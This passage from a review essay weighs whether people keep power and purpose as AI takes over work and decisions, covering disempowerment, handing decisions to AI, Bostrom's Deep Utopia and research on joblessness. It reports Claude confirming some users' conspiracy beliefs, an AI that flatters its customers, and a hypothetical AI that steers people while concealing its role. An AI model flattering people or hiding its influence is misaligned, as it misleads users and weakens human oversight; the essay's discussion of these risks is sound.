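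The last dispute is over whether leaders who see the danger could act together. They may fail to agree because there is no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperating. One of the paper's authors suggested that some leaders would settle for a century of wealth and power and let their AI do as it pleased afterwards. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Davidson thinks a few leaders who deal with one another repeatedly, with AI helping them negotiate, could avoid this.

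His optimism depends on the numbers staying small. When he tried to build the strongest version of the scenario, he imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer an AI that flatters them to one that warns them. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, although the AI in it is somewhat misaligned.

### Would people resist?

Both sides of this exchange focus on leaders and say very little about popular resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers this a serious flaw in the scenario. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss of influence worse but none that would slow the process. In his view, people who see what is happening to them will organise. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm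 labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He expects stronger resistance this time, because many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions.

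Jedlička's examples of resistance had different outcomes. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. The screenwriters won contractual limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed scripts. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist.

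If people lose leverage as they become less necessary, they will be less able to counter gradual disempowerment once it is under way. This counts against Davidson's suggestion to leave much of the work on the problem until later. He argues that people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them.

### Is handing over decisions a loss?

Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions. He calls humans selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and thinks refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. If an AI could negotiate a better peace treaty than any diplomat, the citizens it represented would get more of what they wanted, and in that sense would gain control. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values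 through reflection, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, finds this prospect closer to a dystopia. After three weeks in San Francisco, she reported that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, including an employee of a leading AI company who could see no alternative. In the version she describes, people survive as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, when most of humanity would have consented to it, and how anyone could verify that the AI was benevolent.

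Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports an AI handover, and says the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Amodei has rejected it, but Williams doesn't believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doesn't want a handover either, but he thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

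Part of this disagreement is about whether directing one's own life is valuable in itself. But Teslo's point about consent should also trouble someone who cares only about results. Handing decisions to an AI that does what its developer or user wants means handing them to that developer or user. The case for a handover therefore depends on an AI that serves the public as a whole, and somebody has to judge when engineers have built one. That judgement could be wrong, so a reversible handover would be much safer than a permanent one. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* treats a reversal as likely enough that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

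### Losing the ability to decide

Keeping the institutions may not be enough to preserve people's influence. A reader of that essay commented that people learn to judge difficult work by doing it, so those who only review an AI's proposals will gradually lose their judgement. A finance minister might keep asking sensible questions for years after losing the ability to draw up a budget. As long as the AI did well, nobody would notice, and training people to do the same work would look like a waste of money.

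The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger enfeeblement. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he pointed out that civilisation has survived only because each generation has learned it from the last. If machines can keep everything running, people may lose their reason to learn.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens when individuals rely on AI for personal decisions. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript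 seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In a typical example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agents were conspiring against them. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In 0.018% of all conversations, users showed signs of having already acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written.

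Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the cause may be a change in which users sent ratings. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This is some evidence against Davidson's expectation that people will turn away from AI that harms them, though the ratings may reflect only how users felt at the time.

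The study is about individuals because the researchers analysed one conversation at a time to protect privacy, and a single chat can't show whether a government still needs its citizens. Under their definition, people can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their values, even if they are in prison or correctly believe that their votes no longer matter.

The definition also leaves out most of what worries Russell. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and they give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. That loss is harmless while the satellites work, but Russell is worried about the skills people would need if the machines failed, or if people wanted to make the decisions themselves again.

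## Philosophical arguments: would life keep its purpose?

If the machines never failed and people kept both their income and their influence, the skills that Russell worries about would have no practical use, and someone might fairly ask why she should learn anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the longest answer in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He made his name by warning that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, but he told Levy, in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, that this book assumes everything goes extremely well, with governments competent enough for everybody to get a share. Because the book starts from that assumption, it gives no reason to think that people will keep their wages or their vote.

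### From shallow to deep redundancy

Bostrom uses the term "shallow redundancy" for machines doing all the jobs, and he considers this the easier problem. A LessWrong *Book review* notes that he uses children and retired people, who already live without jobs, to show that unemployment need not be a sign of failure. He wants a culture that prepares people for a life of hobbies, art, sport, nature and good conversation.

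People in that world would still have reasons to make an effort. Someone without a job still has to exercise to be fit and study to speak Portuguese. In deep redundancy those reasons disappear too. Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives two of Bostrom's examples: nanobots condition her body while she sleeps, and an AI edits her brain so that she knows the language without studying it. Bostrom calls a world post-instrumental if no practical purpose requires human effort.

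Amodei's observation that most people are content not to be the best at anything is little help here. A slow runner doesn't mind that others are faster, but until now she has had to run if she wanted a strong heart and legs. If technology could give her those without running, she would lose that reason to run.

Deep redundancy may arrive long after the jobs have gone. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom said that to download a skill into someone's brain, a machine would have to read the connections between her brain cells, work out what they encode, and change perhaps trillions of them without altering her personality too much. He called this a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, people will still have to learn skills themselves.

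### Bostrom's answers, tried on a runner

Suppose a woman has six months to train for a marathon, but a harmless pill would give her the same heart, lungs and legs overnight as the training would. Bostrom has five answers to the fear that life would be futile in a world with such pills. He calls them "five rings of defence", according to The Independent, and not all of them give her a reason to train.

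The first is pleasure. Technology could supply far more of it than anyone feels today, and on Greenberg's podcast *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom said it might be the most important thing of all, however trite that sounds. He may be right, but pleasure on demand would make the marathon less necessary, because the runner could feel the joy of finishing without leaving her bed. People could also take pleasure in almost anything. The writer Calum Chace cites Peer, a fictional character who has made hundreds of thousands of chair legs and happily keeps making more. Peer never feels bored, but few people would want his life.

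So Bostrom adds rich experience, meaning pleasure in a worthy object, such as beauty, truth or goodness. With an enhanced mind, the runner might notice more on one path through a wood at dawn than most poets do in a lifetime. That is a reason to go for a run, but she could take the pill first and enjoy the wood more because she wouldn't be out of breath.

Activity done for its own sake keeps more of its purpose. If she likes running, the pill can't replace it, because it provides only the results of training. But enjoyment gets her out only on pleasant mornings. Without the pill, she also trains on wet February mornings when she would rather stay in bed, because skipping a session would hurt her performance on race day. With the pill, skipping would do no harm, so she would lose that reason to run.

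For the wet morning, Bostrom suggests she adopt a purpose that limits how she can achieve it. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, not by hand. Likewise, she can aim to finish a marathon through her own training, which no pill can replace. She could also abandon this goal, since she invented it. But hundreds of thousands of people already run marathons every year, though hardly any of them need to and they could travel the 42 kilometres by bus, so the pill would change less for them than it first appears.

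Other people can also give someone a purpose. In Bostrom's example, one person wants another to be happy, and the other wants them to do something personally. If the runner's brother asks her to train with him, and she cares about him, she has a reason to train. Getting fit some other way would not give him what he asked for. She didn't invent this reason, and she can't drop it whenever training is unpleasant.

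The last ring extends this to culture and relationships. If robots performed a community's rituals, which they could, the community would no longer be practising its tradition. Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the more likely places for purpose to survive. Replacing a father with a robot that might look after his child better would still destroy something valuable, even if the child never noticed. Bostrom also expects people without urgent needs to become aware of "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors, much as stars become visible when the sun goes down.

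Her brother's request is her best reason to train, but it depends on his wanting to run with her in particular. A friend told Greenberg that she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, and he wondered whether that would be true next year. Bostrom accepts that AI companions could become better friends than many people are. If her brother comes to prefer an AI running partner that never cancels, she will no longer have his request as a reason to train.

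### Two reviewers' doubts

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander reads Bostrom's answers as a series of increasingly strict rules against cheating. He accepts that people would still climb Everest on foot, since they already do so when they could take a helicopter. But he finds it gimmicky for one person to pledge to be sad unless another climbs it, just to give the climber a purpose. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the brother, who wants company and didn't invent that wish to give her a purpose.

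Alexander's doubts about sport are more serious. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell every weightlifter exactly what she would lift in two years' time, and the gold medal would go to whoever missed the fewest training sessions. This might well ruin the Olympics. Such predictions matter less to amateurs, who run marathons even though their watches can already predict their times fairly well. Alexander most likes an idea that Bostrom barely develops, which is to have zones without rescue technology, where a climber who falls can die, and he asks what should happen if she changes her mind while lying in a crevasse.

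Bostrom suggests that intense and beautiful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but Hammerton objects that without a method for weighing one against the other, Bostrom can't show that they would. Hammerton also thinks many readers will see no urgency in a problem that depends on brain editing. Bostrom does give reasons to consider such cases: people may soon have to choose what kind of future they want, and extreme cases reveal what they value for its own sake. The pill example, for instance, separates the runner's wish to be fit from her wish to train. Hammerton complains that Bostrom makes these points at the start and never returns to them.

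According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. If human effort is redundant, nobody's life meets this standard. Bostrom replies that a person can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and he builds his own theory of meaning to allow for this. As Hammerton says, Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals. A simpler reply is that the runner who trains with her brother gives him something no machine can, so she meets Metz's standard in a small way. As long as people want things from one another personally, their effort isn't entirely redundant.

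### Should a superintelligence hold back?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay series *The Fun Theory Sequence* (2009) addresses the same problem. He imagines a computer game that comes with a second program to play the hard parts for you, and argues that if less effort were always better, the ideal game would play itself. He thinks people need challenges whose outcome depends on what they do, so a benevolent superintelligence would have a reason to leave some problems unsolved. It could change the background conditions of life, for example by ending involuntary death, without arranging each person's life.

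Bostrom's runner has a pill in the cupboard and a rule against taking it. On Yudkowsky's view, it might be better if the superintelligence never made the pill. That would remove the temptation, but an AI that simply did what its user wanted would make the pill on request. Somebody would also have to decide which problems to leave to humans. If a superintelligence left cancer to human researchers, their work would matter enormously, but patients would die as a result. Yudkowsky doesn't propose that. The remaining problems would have to matter to people without hurting them much, and it isn't obvious that there are many of those.

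Yudkowsky's essay "Amputation of Destiny" criticises Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which are set in a rich, peaceful civilisation run by vastly intelligent machines called Minds. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds are the main characters. They make the important decisions, and the humans are a supporting cast, even those who go on dangerous missions that a Mind could handle better. He would rather not build superintelligences that are persons, so that they don't displace humans as the main characters.

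Banks saw less to regret. In "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994), he described human labour in the Culture as "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby", and held that people make their own meanings whether they like it or not. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer learns that a Mind could write music as good as his and asks what the point of his work is. The Mind compares him to climbers who struggle up a mountain for days and find people picnicking at the top who came by aircraft. The climbers could also have flown, but they wanted to climb.

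This is close to Bostrom's answer about golf, but Banks also gave Yudkowsky some support. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the one desire that the Culture can't satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless". Climbing mountains apparently isn't enough, so the Culture sets out to improve less fortunate civilisations. A society with no less fortunate neighbours couldn't satisfy the urge that way.

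The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen possible futures. In one, a "protector god" AI helps people so discreetly that they still feel in charge and many doubt it exists.

### Games, work and merging with AI

The philosopher John Danaher would welcome the end of jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people, because employers control too much of their lives and the labour market makes pay and conditions steadily less secure. He admits that automation also threatens achievements outside paid work, such as scientific discovery. In response, he favours a life organised around games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Games let people develop skill and judgement even if nothing else depends on the result. The marathon already fits this definition, so Danaher could reply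 that the runner's pill is against the rules.

His case is easiest to accept for jobs that people dislike. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares 417 occupations. In data from 2013, people found the jobs that were easiest to automate less satisfying and meaningful. In data from 2023, after generative AI appeared, that relationship had disappeared, and the occupations exposed to automation included teachers and therapists, many of whom would not feel freed if a machine took over their work.

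Catholic teaching treats work as part of human dignity. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, repeats Pope Francis's warning against letting technology replace more and more human work. Pope Leo XIV developed the point in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal papal letter on doctrine. He argues that through work people mature, continue God's creation, and build with others what nobody could build alone. He welcomes machines taking over dangerous and repetitive tasks, and he accepts that poor people sometimes need financial help. But he writes that a society that employed only a small fraction of its members would expose many of the others to "forced inactivity" and leave them impoverished as human beings, however advanced its technology.

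Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a critical essay about the encyclical, argues that work in Genesis is first a service to God and only second a way to earn pay, and that Leo doesn't develop this connection. The critic's view of work would survive automation better, because a believer can't delegate her service to God to a robot, just as she can't have it fast for her. Leo's appeal to what people build together is harder to apply if machines could build it all without them.

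The inventor Ray Kurzweil hopes to avoid redundancy by merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots will connect human brains to computers in the 2030s, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied human intelligence millions of times. Whether a person would survive this is disputed. Kurzweil accepts that an exact copy of you would be a different person. But he thinks you would remain yourself if surgeons replaced your brain one small piece at a time, even though the result might be identical to the copy, because the process would be continuous. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that such a merger could end a person's life without anybody noticing, because the replacement would remember that person's childhood and insist that it was the same person.

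Even if the person survives, her effort may not become useful again. If nearly all the thinking happens in a data centre, her brain may contribute as little to the result as the runner's willpower does after the pill.

### What happens to people who stop working

In a US poll cited in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, by Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The paper reviews research on people who already live without paid work or could afford to. Unemployed people's daily mood often holds up, since they have more free time, but they are less satisfied with their lives and have worse mental health. A Danish study of plant closures found that mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the year of the job loss and still 11% higher 20 years later, despite the country's generous welfare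 system.

Most retired people do well. One study found that retiring had little effect on the well-being of about 70% of people, while 25% declined at first and then recovered, and 5% improved. It found no group that declined permanently, though it left out people who died within about eight years of retiring. Among the 20 to 30% who feel they were forced to retire, the results look more like those of unemployment.

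When unemployed Germans reached retirement age, their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine stayed almost the same. The main change was that they were no longer expected to have a job. British research also found that unemployment does less harm to people whose partners or neighbours are out of work too. Much of the harm may therefore be shame, which would fade if hardly anyone had a job. This supports Bostrom's view that shallow redundancy is the easier problem.

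Lottery winners give more reason for doubt. In Swedish and American studies, 85 to 89% kept working, though the average prize ranged from nearly $400,000 to $7.2 million. They may have valued the work itself, or they may have felt the same pressure as everyone else to have a job.

A little work may be enough to protect mental health. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues, in *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), used surveys that followed 71,113 British people of working age between 2009 and 2018. When people without jobs started working up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. People who find such jobs may already be recovering, so the work itself may explain less of the drop. Chan and colleagues report a similar threshold for older volunteers, who benefit from as little as an hour a week.

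OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, tested the effect of money alone. From late 2020 it paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, chosen at random, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. In the first results, published in 2024, the people on $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. Chan and colleagues call basic income "highly insufficient" for well-being, which is a strong claim for a review that leaves out basic-income trials. OpenResearch's results are consistent with that claim, but the trial doesn't show what people would need besides money if their jobs vanished, because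 most participants kept their jobs.

Neither kind of research reproduces a society that has no use for anyone's work. The unemployed people in these studies lived among neighbours with jobs, which probably made them feel worse than if everyone had been out of work. Part-time workers and volunteers had the advantage that somebody was relying on them, and that could disappear. These differences distort the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which matters more. OpenResearch's participants also knew that the payments would stop after three years, so giving up a job would have been risky.

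The Gulf states may come closest to a society that doesn't need its citizens' work. In 2001 most of them employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones, which researchers attribute to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. But even officials with very little to do are still needed by citizens who come to them for permits.
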